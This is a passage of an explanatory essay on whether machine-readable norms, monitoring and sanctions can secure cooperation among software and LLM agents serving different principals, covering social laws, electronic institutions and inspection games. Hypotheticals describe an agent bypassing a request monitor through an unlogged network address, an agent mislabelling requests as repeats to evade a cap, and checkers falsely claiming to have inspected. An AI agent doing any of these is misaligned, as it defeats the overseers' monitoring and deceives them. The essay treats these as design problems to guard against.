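# Whether coded rules can secure cooperation among software agents that differ, change and serve different principals

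## Software agents, their principals and the rules between them

A software agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal without a human directing every step. Examples include programs that bid in advertising auctions, adjust prices in online shops or write code for shared repositories. Each acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. When agents of different principals use the same market, codebase or website, what one agent does changes what the others can get, and their principals may want different things. One response is to write the rules of the shared place in code or another machine-readable form, and to enforce them with monitoring and penalties. Computer scientists have long asked whether such rules can make agents cooperate when the agents differ, change and serve different principals, and the spread of agents that run on language models has made the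 question a practical one.

### Agents and the people behind them

Computer scientists have long studied groups of such programs as multi-agent systems, in which one agent's behaviour can depend on another's. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that the classic literature requires of an agent: autonomy (it runs without direct intervention), reactivity (it responds to changes around it), pro-activeness (it takes the initiative towards a goal) and social ability (it can interact with other agents).

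Programmers wrote out an agent's goals and plans explicitly in older systems, whereas a large language model (LLM) makes the decisions in an LLM agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study prepared for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out using the agent's tools, and the outcome goes back to the model as text for the next round.

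A classic rule-based program had an explicit store of facts and rules, and adding an entry changed its behaviour from then on. A language model has no such store. Bădică and colleagues explain that a fact in the prompt lasts only for the current query or session, and that a permanent change requires retraining. Anyone who writes rules for an LLM agent must therefore supply them again in each new query or session, or retrain the model, and the agent may still break a rule that is in its prompt.

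In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) consider whether the rules of a virtual marketplace bind the software agents that trade there or the agents' principals. They argue that in most commercial uses the agent merely represents someone, so the rules apply to the people behind it. They compare this to a business owner having an accountant prepare a government filing, where the owner bears the consequences if the filing breaks the rules.

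Rules are hardest to apply in an open system, where agents from any builder may enter and leave, so no one controls or can inspect them all. Noriega and colleagues expect these agents to have conflicting goals and hidden internals, and some to be malicious or incompetent. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) points out that an agent can also leave and rejoin under a different identity, which makes records unreliable for any scheme that relies on remembering offenders.

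### A shared service and the dilemma in it

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, share one computing service. It can handle 90 requests a minute without slowing down, so each firm's share is 30. Each firm has an agent that sends requests for it. An agent that sends 60 gets more of its own work done but slows the service for all three firms.

Reid and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a team of agents shares a pool of credits that refills once a day. No single agent has a reason to conserve credits, so the pool runs out well before the refill and every task stalls, including those of agents that used few credits.

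Take just two of the agents, A's and B's. The standard model of their position is the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate, give it these payoffs (A's comes first in each cell):

| | B keeps to its share | B exceeds its share |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to its share** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A exceeds its share** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

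When an agent keeps to its share, it loses 1 and the other agent gains 2. If B keeps to its share, A gets 2 by doing the same and 3 by exceeding its share. If B exceeds its share, A gets 0 by keeping to its own and 1 by exceeding it. So A does better by exceeding its share whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both then get 1, although both would have got 2 if they had kept to their shares. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting although all would be better off if all cooperated.

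An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In symbols, for every agent *i* and every alternative strategy *s′ᵢ*, the payoff *uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)* is at least *uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)*, where *s₋ᵢ* is the other agents' strategies. The bottom-right cell of the table is the only equilibrium. At (2, 2), either agent can raise its payoff to 3 by switching, and in the two mixed cells, the agent with 0 can raise its payoff to 1. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it may not be good for any agent.

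Adding a third firm changes the payoffs but not the incentive to defect. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues use, each agent starts with one unit and may put it into a common pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each ends with 1.5. If one agent defects by keeping its unit, it ends with 2 and the others with 1. If all defect, each ends with 1, and if only one contributes, it ends with 0.5. Contributing always leaves an agent half a unit worse off than defecting, whatever the other two do.

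Current models behave much as the table predicts. Tewolde and colleagues told six language models to maximise their own points in one-shot dilemmas, and five of them defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Because the others took advantage of it, it averaged −0.13 on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

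The severity of the dilemma depends on how scarce the shared resource is. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared, self-renewing energy reserve and told each to keep its own operation going. The agents left the reserve intact as long as demand stayed within the peak rate of renewal, but overdrew it when renewal was slower. All four agents in each trial ran on the same model family, so overuse can occur even when agents do not differ.

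Groups of agents can also use too little of a resource, and a rule that only punishes overuse would not correct this. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) models agents that repeatedly decide whether to draw on a limited resource, and it counts the case where no one draws as a failure, along with the case where everyone does. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that agents left new capacity idle.

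### Rules an agent can break and rules it cannot

A norm is a rule about what agents must, may or must not do, and an agent may be able to break it. A norm for the shared service could be that no agent sends more than 30 requests a minute. The two ways to uphold a norm are regimentation and enforcement. Regimentation means building the system so that the forbidden action cannot take effect. For example, the server at the entrance discards the thirty-first request. Enforcement leaves the action possible, but detects it and attaches a consequence. The request goes through, the server logs it, and firm A gets a bill or a slower connection the next day.

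Noriega and colleagues trace the distinction to the researchers Jones and Sergot, and remark that a rule no agent can break looks more like a physical law than a norm.

Regimentation needs no penalties and catches every case it covers, but *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. Noriega and colleagues illustrate this limit with a bank, whose software can prevent an account from being overdrawn but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. The server in the example can count requests, but it cannot detect whether firm B has opened a second account under another name.

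The other weakness of blocking violations is that it also blocks justified exceptions. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. Similarly, if firm C's agent is routing ambulances during a flood, discarding its thirty-first request does harm that the limit's writers didn't intend. Under enforcement, the agent can exceed the limit, and C can pay the penalty or argue its case afterwards.

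Enforcement requires someone to watch for violations, because a violation that no one detects has no consequence. It also requires a sanction, a penalty imposed on an agent for breaking a norm, which the offender may resist as well. *Governing Governance* gives the example of a train, where passengers should buy a ticket before boarding, those who board without one should pay a fine, and the guard should throw off anyone who refuses to pay. Such a chain has to end in an act that the offender cannot block. For the shared service, that act is closing the account, so even enforcement depends on a little regimentation.

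Sanctions raise a further problem when the offender is software. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes their purpose as encouraging future compliance, which requires something that outlasts the sanction and can change its behaviour in response. Reid and colleagues point out that agents' identities are transient and that dismissal or liability does not deter them. A fine on firm A may still work, because A can reconfigure its agent, but a bad mark against one running copy probably won't if A is going to delete that copy tonight.

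Norms are usually part of an institution, which is a set of norms together with the roles, records and procedures used to apply and enforce them. For the three firms, the institution consists of the limit, the log of requests, a person or program that reads the log, and a way to settle disputes. An institution may also provide for norm revision, which means changing the rules of a running system by a procedure that is itself part of the rules. For example, the firms might agree that any two of them can vote to change the shares.

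*Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2007) defines a normative multi-agent system as one in which agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and which specifies how, and how far, the agents may modify them. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) sketches a way to revise norms without a vote, in which software monitors a running system, sanctions violations, checks whether the system is meeting its objectives, and uses the result to decide whether and how the norms should change.

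### Three separate difficulties

Agents in shared systems tend to have different goals and different principals, and to change over time. Each of these causes problems even without the others, which is easiest to see by varying one and holding the others fixed.

Suppose one firm owns all three agents and never updates them, so they differ only in their goals. One answers customers and must be fast, another runs a cheap overnight job, and the third collects as much data as it can. A penalty that slows offenders down hurts the customer-service agent badly but barely affects the overnight job. The agents may also gain different amounts from breaking the rule. If exceeding its share is worth 1 to one agent and 5 to another, a penalty of 2 deters only the agent that gains 1. To deter all three with a single rule, the rule-maker must either set a penalty large enough for the agent that gains most,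 which may be ruinous for the others, or know each agent's goals, which it may not.

If all three agents have the same goal and the same owner but one of them is replaced every month, the new version may pack so much work into each request that counting requests no longer measures the load. It may also find a gap in the rules that the old version never tried, and the record of violations belongs to a program that no longer runs. All of this can happen without anyone intending it. Reid and colleagues use the term "adaptation pressures" for the tendency of repeated interaction to favour strategies that extract more, whether or not the principals condone them. A firm applies this pressure when it keeps whichever version finishes the most work.

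The final case is three identical copies of one agent, with identical instructions to finish the firm's work and no updates. If one firm owns all three, a manager can solve the problem by setting the same limit in each, but no manager can do that if three firms own them. Each firm sees only its own logs, and a firm that restrains its agent bears the whole loss while the other two share in the benefit. Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint fails here, because counterparties that do not hold back quickly extract more than the organisation that does. They want the shared framework to impose the limit, through prices, quotas or rationing at the service itself. For precedent they cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom, whose work on human commons found that shared resources can last under conditions that include monitoring, enforceable quotas and sanctions that increase gradually.

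### Who is in a position to make the rules

Those remedies require someone who can impose them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can set whatever rules it likes. The shared service falls here if A, B and C are departments of one company. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a platform, but each controls only its own agents. Examples are three independent firms with a joint agreement on the service, and contributors who send coding agents to the same open-source project. In open environments, such as a public service that any agent on the internet can call, no central authority governs the agents, and the sensible default is to distrust and verify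 every counterpart. Some common governance can still grow there if participants voluntarily adopt shared standards, though this would require identity systems and legal duties.

An organisation can misjudge its tier. For example, a company that builds a support agent for human customers no longer governs the whole system once a customer has their own agent do the talking, but the company may believe it still does.

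Reid and colleagues found that, as of mid-2026, few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to each other. Agents working for different people mostly came into contact by accident, through shared documents, calendars and codebases. The finding comes from consultations with a selection of firms, and it will date quickly because the market is changing fast. Still, it suggests that many agents come to share a resource before anyone has written rules for sharing it.

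### What "secure cooperation" could mean

A designer who claims that a rule secures cooperation may mean any of four things. Each serves as a separate test of the rule, because evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

1. Cooperation is possible in equilibrium. Under the new rules, there is at least one set of strategies in which the agents cooperate and none gains by departing alone. Tewolde and colleagues prove this for four mechanisms, a mechanism being a change to the rules of an interaction that alters which behaviour is in each agent's interest. Theirs are repeated play, reputation records, mediators that decide on the agents' behalf, and contracts with payments. Whenever some outcome is better for every agent than an existing equilibrium, each of the four can sustain it, provided, for repetition and reputation, that another round is likely enough.

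2. Bad outcomes are excluded. The same theorem does not deliver this, as its authors note: with the mechanism in place, everyone defecting throughout remains an equilibrium in their dilemmas. Agents that expect the worst of each other can stay in the bottom-right cell of the table under rules that would have supported the top-left one.

3. Cooperation survives agents that exploit it. Equilibrium rules out gains from departing alone, by agents whose options and payoffs the designer has described correctly. Firms A and B might depart together at C's expense, or use a second account that the model left out. An agent might also build up trust and defect when the stakes are highest, a pattern that Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal.

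4. Cooperation survives change in the agents or their circumstances. Tewolde and colleagues test part of this by simulating a population that shifts towards whichever models score best. In one three-player game with contracts, a model that ranked second of six in the starting mix finished second-worst after the shift, though cooperation across the mechanisms rose. Their simulation changes only how common each of six fixed models is, in a game that stays the same. A retrained agent with a new trick, or a service whose capacity halves overnight, is a harder case.

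## Formal models of rules fixed at design time

One line of formal work on rules for agents assumes that agents obey, without modeling payoffs, and determines which rules would let every agent get its work done. The results are exact, and they give a designer a guarantee before any agent runs, as long as the agents and the system match the model.

### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had in mind a project to put about 100 mobile robots in a Stanford building, with members of the department each programming their own. A single programmer could not reasonably write all the programs, and would have to revise them whenever a robot joined or left. If the robots instead negotiated at every encounter, or appealed to a central controller, they might do little else. As a middle way, Shoham and Tennenholtz propose social laws, which restrict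 what every agent may do, for example by requiring robots to keep to the right of the path. Each programmer loses some options but can rely on the other robots to follow the same law.

The worked example is a group of robots on a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Two robots collide if they are in the same cell. Each robot receives destinations at unpredictable times.

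If the robots cannot sense each other, a safe law is to make them all move constantly along one fixed loop that passes through every cell. No robot catches another, and on an *n* by *n* grid each reaches any destination in a number of steps that grows with *n*². But the law is very wasteful, since on a 100 by 100 grid a robot whose destination is the cell directly behind it must travel almost 10,000 steps.

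A better law is possible if each robot can sense the cells next to it. This law lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and a robot may turn only a few times before it leaves the streets for the block that contains its destination. Inside the block it follows a prescribed route with prescribed waits. A trip that takes *t* steps on an empty grid takes about *t* + 2*n* under this law, so a trip of *n* steps takes roughly three times as long. The proof requires a large grid with few robots, whose number may grow no faster than the square root of *n*. The robots still choose where to go and in what order.

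The general definition covers any set of states and actions. A law is a set of pairs (*a*, *φ*), each of which forbids action *a* in every state where condition *φ* is true. The designer also chooses focal states, which an agent may need to start from or reach. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a lawful plan that takes it from one to the other whatever the other agents lawfully do.

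A law can fail this test by being too loose or too strict. Suppose the shared service handles 90 requests a minute, and each of the three firms' agents must be able to get 30 through at full speed. A cap of 40 per agent is too loose, because the other two agents could lawfully send 80 and leave room for only 10. A cap of 20 is too strict, because no agent could send its 30. A cap of 30 is useful, because the other two can send at most 60, which leaves room for 30.

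More than one law may be useful. If each agent needs only 20 requests a minute, any cap from 20 to 35 will do. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) recommend the useful law that constrains the agents least, here the cap of 35. This law gives an agent the most freedom to change its behaviour when its abilities or objectives change, without interfering with the others.

### The difficulty of finding a useful law

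Simple arithmetic gives the right cap for three firms, but Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law in general is NP-complete. For such problems, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which in this model is the number of states an agent can be in.

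The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. Given a list of clauses that each offer three alternatives, such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause is true. Shoham and Tennenholtz turn the list into a chain of states with one step per clause. At each step, three actions could take the agent forward, one per alternative. The action for *x* works only if the law forbids the action for not-*x*, and vice versa, so no law can make both work. A law that gets the agent to the end of the chain therefore gives a consistent assignment that satisfies every clause. Any quick method for finding useful laws would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

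The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ways each state can change is limited and three further conditions hold: the number of focal states is fixed, every plan passes through the same sequence of states each time, and every plan is short (roughly the logarithm of the number of states). If the designer drops any one of these three conditions, the problem is NP-complete again. Designers can also make the problem tractable by building agents from separate components, such as a robot's location, orientation and arm position, so that only a few laws affect each component.

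NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a designer can accept a long computation if it runs only once, before the system starts. However, Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that one run is enough only while the system's characteristics stay the same, and in an open system they may change.

They also assume that every agent obeys, and they list the effect of rogue agents as an open question. Tennenholtz (1998) adds that when each agent has a different designer, following some laws may be irrational. The cap of 30, for example, is useful, yet each firm gains by exceeding it. A useful law may therefore fail even the weakest test of secure cooperation, which is that cooperating is an equilibrium.

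### When some agents do not comply

In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (2009), Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge drop the assumption that every agent obeys the law. An agent may break a law because a message about it got lost, because the agent benefits from breaking it, or because the agent is a virus. They doubt that penalties can always deal with this, since violations can be hard to detect and penalties hard to impose across national borders. They ask how much compliance a law needs to achieve its purpose.

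One formal model represents the system as a map of states joined by arrows. Each arrow is a possible move by one agent, and the law marks some arrows as forbidden. To see what happens when only one group complies, one deletes its members' forbidden arrows, leaves everyone else's in place, and checks whether the objective still holds. A group is sufficient if the objective holds whenever all its members comply, whatever the others do. It is necessary if the objective holds only when all its members comply.

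Their example is a conference computer room with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent *a* needs the printer and a PC at the same time, *b* needs the printer and a scanner, *c* needs a scanner and a PC, and *d* needs only a scanner. Under the law, an agent that holds everything it needs must release it all at its next turn. The objective is for every agent to keep getting what it needs.

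Compliance by both *a* and *b* is necessary, because either could keep the only printer for good. It is not sufficient, because *c* and *d* could keep the two scanners and *b* would never get one. The objective holds if *c* or *d* also complies.

Ågotnes and colleagues define a law's resilience as the largest number of agents that can break it without defeating the objective, no matter which agents they are. In the computer room the resilience is 0, since *a* alone can ruin the scheme. If *a* leaves, it is enough for any two of the remaining three agents to comply, so the resilience rises to 1. If all four agents need only a PC, the resilience is 2. The release rule is the same in all three cases, so its resilience depends on which agents are present and what they need.

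In the shared service, the cap of 30 has a resilience of 0 because one agent sending 60 requests would raise the total to 120 and slow the service for everyone. If the firms paid for a capacity of 120, the service could absorb one such offender, and the resilience would be 1. Spare capacity can replace some enforcement, but only if the designer correctly estimates the worst an offender can do. An agent that sends 100 requests would overload the larger service too.

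How hard it is to check that a group is sufficient depends on the objective. If something must hold in every possible future, such as the service never overloading, extra compliance can only help, so it is enough to check the case where only the group complies. A computer can do this quickly. But if something must remain possible, extra compliance may remove the move that made it possible, so every larger group that includes it needs checking as well. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that the general problem is co-NP-complete, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no counterexample. Under standard assumptions, designing a law for which a given group of reliable agents is sufficient is harder still.

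This analysis is relevant to whether cooperation survives agents that exploit it, and designers can use it without knowing why an agent might break the law. But it does not estimate how many agents will comply.

### Electronic institutions

Another response to disobedience is regimentation, which an electronic institution provides for agents that interact through messages. In *Communicating Open Systems*, d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues explain the idea with the Spanish fish market, an auction house with strict rules about who may trade, when, and in what form.

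The designer begins with a common language and a set of roles, such as buyer, seller and auctioneer. Rules apply to roles rather than to particular agents, so any newcomer can take up a role and its rules. The designer then divides the institution's business into scenes, which are meetings with a fixed script. Registration, the auction and payment are separate scenes in the fish market.

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes the script as a graph. Each node is a point in the conversation, and each arrow is labelled with either a kind of message or a time limit that moves the conversation to the next point. An arrow can also have conditions that depend on earlier messages, such as one that lets a buyer accept only the lowest offer of the round. Another graph shows which scenes an agent in a given role may enter next. The designer also writes rules for obligations that arise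 in one scene and may fall due in another, such as a buyer's duty to pay after accepting an offer.

AMELI is the software that runs such an institution. It gives each agent a program called a governor, which is the only part of the system the agent can communicate with. A buyer's agent sends its bid to its governor, which passes it to another program, the scene manager. The scene manager checks that the bid matches an arrow out of the current point in the script and meets the arrow's conditions. If so, it updates the state of the scene and delivers the bid through the recipients' governors. Otherwise it rejects the bid, and the governor tells the agent that the bid failed. In a demonstration by Esteva and colleagues, a buyer called BIGWire bid for 0 units at 18 euros, and the scene manager rejected the bid.

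This suits open systems well because the institution needs no access to an agent's internals. A participant can use any programming language that can open a communication channel. The rules are in a separate file, so changing them means loading a new file rather than rewriting the software. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) lists electronic institutions among the sources of its software for governing language-model agents.

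Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, object that agents in AMELI can never violate a norm, which reduces their autonomy and makes the system less flexible. A filter can also only stop a message that an agent should not send. It cannot produce one that the agent should send and doesn't. AMELI's governor, for example, keeps a list of unpaid debts and informs the buyer of them, but the buyer still has to make the payment.

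### How designers write norms

A norm that agents can break needs more detail than a filter, because the system must detect violations and determine their consequences. Formal languages for norms distinguish obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Most norms apply only under some condition and for a limited time. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), for example, one action can trigger a ban on another for a set period. The service's cap could take this form, with an agent's thirtieth request in a minute triggering a ban on further requests until that minute ends.

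*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* presents a language in which an obligation has the parts below, with a fine in the shared service as the example.

| Part of the norm | Shared-service example |
|---|---|
| Activation condition | The log shows more than 30 requests from an agent in one minute |
| Agent bound | The agent that sent them |
| Obligation | Pay 5 credits |
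| Deadline | 24 hours |
| Maintenance condition | The agent's account is still open |
| Sanction rule | If the agent has not paid, and is not handling an emergency, close its account |

The obligation becomes active when the log records the excess. It is fulfilled if the agent pays in time, is unfulfilled if the deadline passes first, and lapses if the account closes before either happens. The sanction rule has its own condition, so the designer can add exceptions such as emergencies. The language can also impose obligations on the enforcer. In the paper's example, an agent called Bob has two seconds to collect a fine from another agent. If Bob fails, the system removes it.

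Such a norm can refer to "overuse" or "theft" only if something connects those words to events a computer can record. The philosopher John Searle's formula for this connection is "A counts as B in context C", where A is a brute fact, true regardless of any institution, and B is an institutional fact, which exists only because of the rule. In an example from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing unless the person leaving is the shop's manager. *Governing Governance* reports Searle's view that obligations could not exist without rules of this kind.

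Dastani and colleagues build counts-as rules into a small programming language and demonstrate it in a simulated train station. When an agent attempts an action, the program computes the resulting state and applies the counts-as rules to it. Being on the platform without a ticket counts as an ordinary violation, for which a separate sanction rule imposes a fine of 10 euros. Being on the train without a ticket counts as a specially marked violation that the program always prevents, so the attempt to board has no effect. A designer can therefore choose, for each rule, whether to punish violations (enforcement) or prevent them (regimentation).

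### Where the guarantees fail

All of these guarantees are proved for a model, and they apply to a real system only if three conditions hold. The shared service can break each condition.

The first condition is that every relevant action passes a checkpoint. In an electronic institution, agents can interact only through messages, and d'Inverno and colleagues compare this to chess by post, where sending a move is making it. Dastani and colleagues likewise assume that the system observes every action and determines its effects. An auction bid fits this condition well because it is only a message, but load on a computer is a physical event. Suppose firm A's agent finds an old network address that leads to the machines without going through the entrance server. Its requests use up capacity but are not counted, so the service slows down even though all the recorded traffic is lawful.

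Murray-Rust, Papapanagiotou and Robertson (2015) propose "shadow institutions" for settings where an institution no longer controls what agents can do. Their software uses matching rules to translate free conversation into formal steps, so it can follow the agents' interactions without restricting them. This replaces prevention with observation, which is also demanding. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call detecting violations a persistent bottleneck in open systems.

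The designer must also know which goals matter, since a law is useful only with respect to the focal states the designer chose. Suppose firm C takes on a job that needs 50 requests in one minute of each hour and none in the rest. The cap of 30 a minute blocks the job even if the service is otherwise idle, although C would average less than one request a minute. The firms could replace the cap with an hourly allowance of 1,800 requests each, the same total, but then all three agents could send a burst in the same minute, and none could count on getting 30 requests a minute.

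If C's agent breaks the cap to get the job done, the rule may need changing. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose sorting violations by type. The institution would sanction some violations and also record them as signals for reform, but would only sanction those committed by trolls. It would then need a procedure for revising norms, which a law fixed at design time lacks.

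Finally, the categories in the code have to match events in the world. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) use the term "grounding" for the link between an institution's abstract terms and a particular setting. For instance, when children play football in a meadow, two trees can serve as goalposts. Someone has to supply the grounding, and proofs about the norms take it as given.

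In the shared service, the grounding is a rule that more than 30 logged requests in a minute count as overuse. Suppose a network fault cuts off replies to firm B's agent, which keeps resending the same requests. The log then contains 45 entries, although the machines did the work of only 25, and B is fined for a load it did not cause. The firms could exempt requests marked as repeats, but firm A's agent could then avoid the cap by marking new requests as repeats. To prevent that, the server would have to compare the contents of requests, and it has never recorded those contents. A formal check of the program could confirm that every agent with more than 30 counted entries is fined, but it would not test whether those entries were overuse.

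## Game theory of enforcement and commitment

Models of social laws and electronic institutions leave out what an agent gains by breaking a rule. Game theorists start from that gain and work out which penalties, records or agreements would make an agent better off complying.

### How large a fine must be

Suppose firm A's agent gains *g* each time it exceeds its share, the service detects a violation with probability *q*, and the fine is *F*. If the agent keeps its gain even when caught, it nets *g* − *qF* per violation on average, so the fine deters violations if *qF* is at least *g*. In the standard dilemma *g* is 1, so a service that detects one violation in four needs a fine of 4. A service that detects one in a hundred needs a fine of 100, and firm A might abandon its account rather than pay that.

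This formula takes the chance of detection as fixed. But detection takes effort, and whoever does it may stop if there is nothing to find. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, credit this point to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a responsive opponent as a fixed risk.

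### When monitoring is costly

The inspection game gives the monitor a choice too. Game theorists first developed it in the 1960s for arms-control treaties, according to Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*. An agent decides whether to violate a rule, and a monitor decides at the same time whether to look. The agent gains *g* from a violation that the monitor misses and loses *F* overall from one that the monitor catches. Looking costs the monitor *c*, and a catch earns it *v*. With *g* = 1, *F* = 4, *c* = 1 and *v* = 10, the payoffs are as follows (the agent's comes first):

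| | Monitor looks | Monitor does not look |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent violates** | −4, 9 | 1, 0 |
| **Agent complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If the agent violates, the monitor does better to look, and then the agent does better to comply. But if the agent complies, the monitor saves 1 by not looking, and then the agent does better to violate. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides act at random and each one's probabilities leave the other with nothing to gain by switching. If the monitor looks with probability *q* and the agent violates with probability *p*, this requires:

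- (1 − *q*)*g* − *qF* = 0, so *q* = *g*/(*g* + *F*) = 1/5
- *pv* − *c* = 0, so *p* = *c*/*v* = 1/10

The monitor therefore looks a fifth of the time, and the agent violates the rule a tenth of the time.

The size of the fine has no effect on how often the agent violates the rule. If *F* doubles to 8, the monitor looks only a ninth of the time and the agent still violates a tenth of the time, so undetected violations rise from 8% of rounds to about 9%. Halving the cost of looking, however, halves the rate of violations.

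This result depends on the inspector's payoffs. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version, the inspector keeps the fine and bears a loss whenever a violator escapes. The violation rate is then *c*/(*λ*(*l* + *f*)), where *c* is the cost of an inspection, *l* is the violator's gain (and the inspector's loss), *f* is the fine, and *λ* is the chance that an inspection catches a violator. A larger fine gives the inspector more reason to inspect, so violations fall. With *l* = 1, *c* = 1 and inspections that never miss, raising the fine from 4 to 9 cuts the violation rate from 1/5 to 1/10. If inspections catch only half of violators, both rates double.

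A monitor can also do better by committing to a strategy in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes an inspector who becomes a "leader" by announcing a strategy and being bound by it. In the example, the service could publish a program that checks at random 21% of the time. A violation would then bring the agent 0.79 − 0.84 = −0.05 on average, so the agent would always comply. The monitor would spend 0.21 a round on checks and never catch a violation, which would tempt a human inspector to stop checking. A program can keep checking, provided that the service funds the checks and nobody can secretly turn them off.

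All these calculations assume that both sides work out their best strategy. Ishikawa and Fontanari instead simulate citizens and inspectors who copy peers with higher payoffs. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles around the mixed equilibrium. In finite ones, chance eventually ends the cycle, with either everyone or no one committing crimes. Large penalties make the crime-free ending more likely, so the size of the fine matters after all. Penalties barely above the gain from crime also work well, and the risk of universal crime is highest at intermediate penalties. Nobody in this model tries a strategy that has died out, but in an open system a newcomer can reintroduce violations at any time.

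### Paying agents to monitor each other

Fines may be impossible to collect in an open system, because an offender can leave and return under another name. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a scheme without fines. In its example, agents post content on a website where a norm forbids certain posts, such as copyrighted images. The agents check each other's posts and earn tokens for finding violations.

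In each round, the site picks an agent at random to post. Posting is worth 1 to the agent and costs it one token. Other agents may volunteer to check the post, which takes the chosen checker a small amount of effort. If the checker finds a violation, the site discards the post and the checker receives 1/*b* tokens, where *b* is the share of posts that are bad. If a fifth of posts are bad, finding a violation earns 5 tokens, so a check earns one token on average, enough for one post.

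Each agent volunteers whenever it has fewer than a set number of tokens. If too many tokens are in circulation, no one needs to volunteer, and if too few are, agents that want to post cannot pay. To keep the total constant, the poster gives its token to a random agent, and if the checker finds something, another random agent pays the checker.

The scheme's success depends on why agents break the norm. If bad posts are accidents that bring the poster no extra benefit, perfect enforcement is possible, because accidents keep happening and checkers always have something to find. With enough agents who care enough about future payoffs, there is an approximate equilibrium in which an agent checks every post and no bad post gets through. "Approximate" means that no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating alone.

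If agents break the norm on purpose because a bad post is worth *κ* > 1 to them, no equilibrium has perfect enforcement. Under perfect enforcement, a checker would catch every bad post, so agents would never post one. Checkers would then have nothing to find, so they would save effort by claiming to have checked when they hadn't. But then agents would gain by posting bad content, so perfect enforcement can't be an equilibrium. The same cycle occurs in the inspection game.

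The designer can still make violations as rare as it likes. After the agent submits a post, the site decides at random whether to check it, with a 1 − 1/*κ* probability of checking. If *κ* is 2, the site checks half of all posts. A bad post then gets through half the time and is worth 2 × ½ = 1 on average, the same as a good one. The inspection game's formula gives the same rate, since the agent gains *κ* − 1 if a bad post gets through and loses the 1 that a good post would have earned if the bad post is caught.

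Agents are now indifferent between good and bad posts, so the site can steer them towards a target rate of violations. It checks more often when violations are above the target and less often when they are below it. If the target is 1%, a checker earns 100 tokens for each violation it finds. The target can be tiny but not zero, because checkers earn tokens only by finding violations.

The scheme also deals with some forms of cheating. Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent that has spent its tokens cannot get more by leaving and rejoining. If two agents agree that one will post something bad for the other to find, they are as likely to pay the reward as to receive it, because the site picks both the checker and the agent that pays at random. Malicious agents are a bigger problem, since in the basic version a single one can bring down the whole system by lying about how many tokens each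 agent holds. Known methods for reaching agreement among unreliable computers can prevent this if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious.

The proofs apply to "sufficiently large" populations, so the paper uses simulations to find out how large that is. In one set, there were two tokens per agent, a fifth of posts were bad, and agents volunteered when they had fewer than five tokens. With 1,000 agents, the token distribution stayed very close to the predicted one for a million rounds. With 100 agents, it strayed about ten times as far, which may still be tolerable, according to the paper. The system settled after about five rounds per agent, even from an extreme starting distribution. These simulations show that tokens circulate as predicted if agents follow the volunteering rule, but they do not test whether agents would choose to follow it. The paper also describes an equilibrium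 in which no one ever volunteers.

The scheme also assumes that anyone can verify a violation once a checker points it out. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) extends the scheme to norms whose violation is a matter of judgement. It combines tokens with peer prediction, which rewards reports according to how they relate to other agents' reports. A post then counts as a violation if most of the community would consider it unacceptable, so the system enforces the majority's opinion.

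### Four routes to rational cooperation

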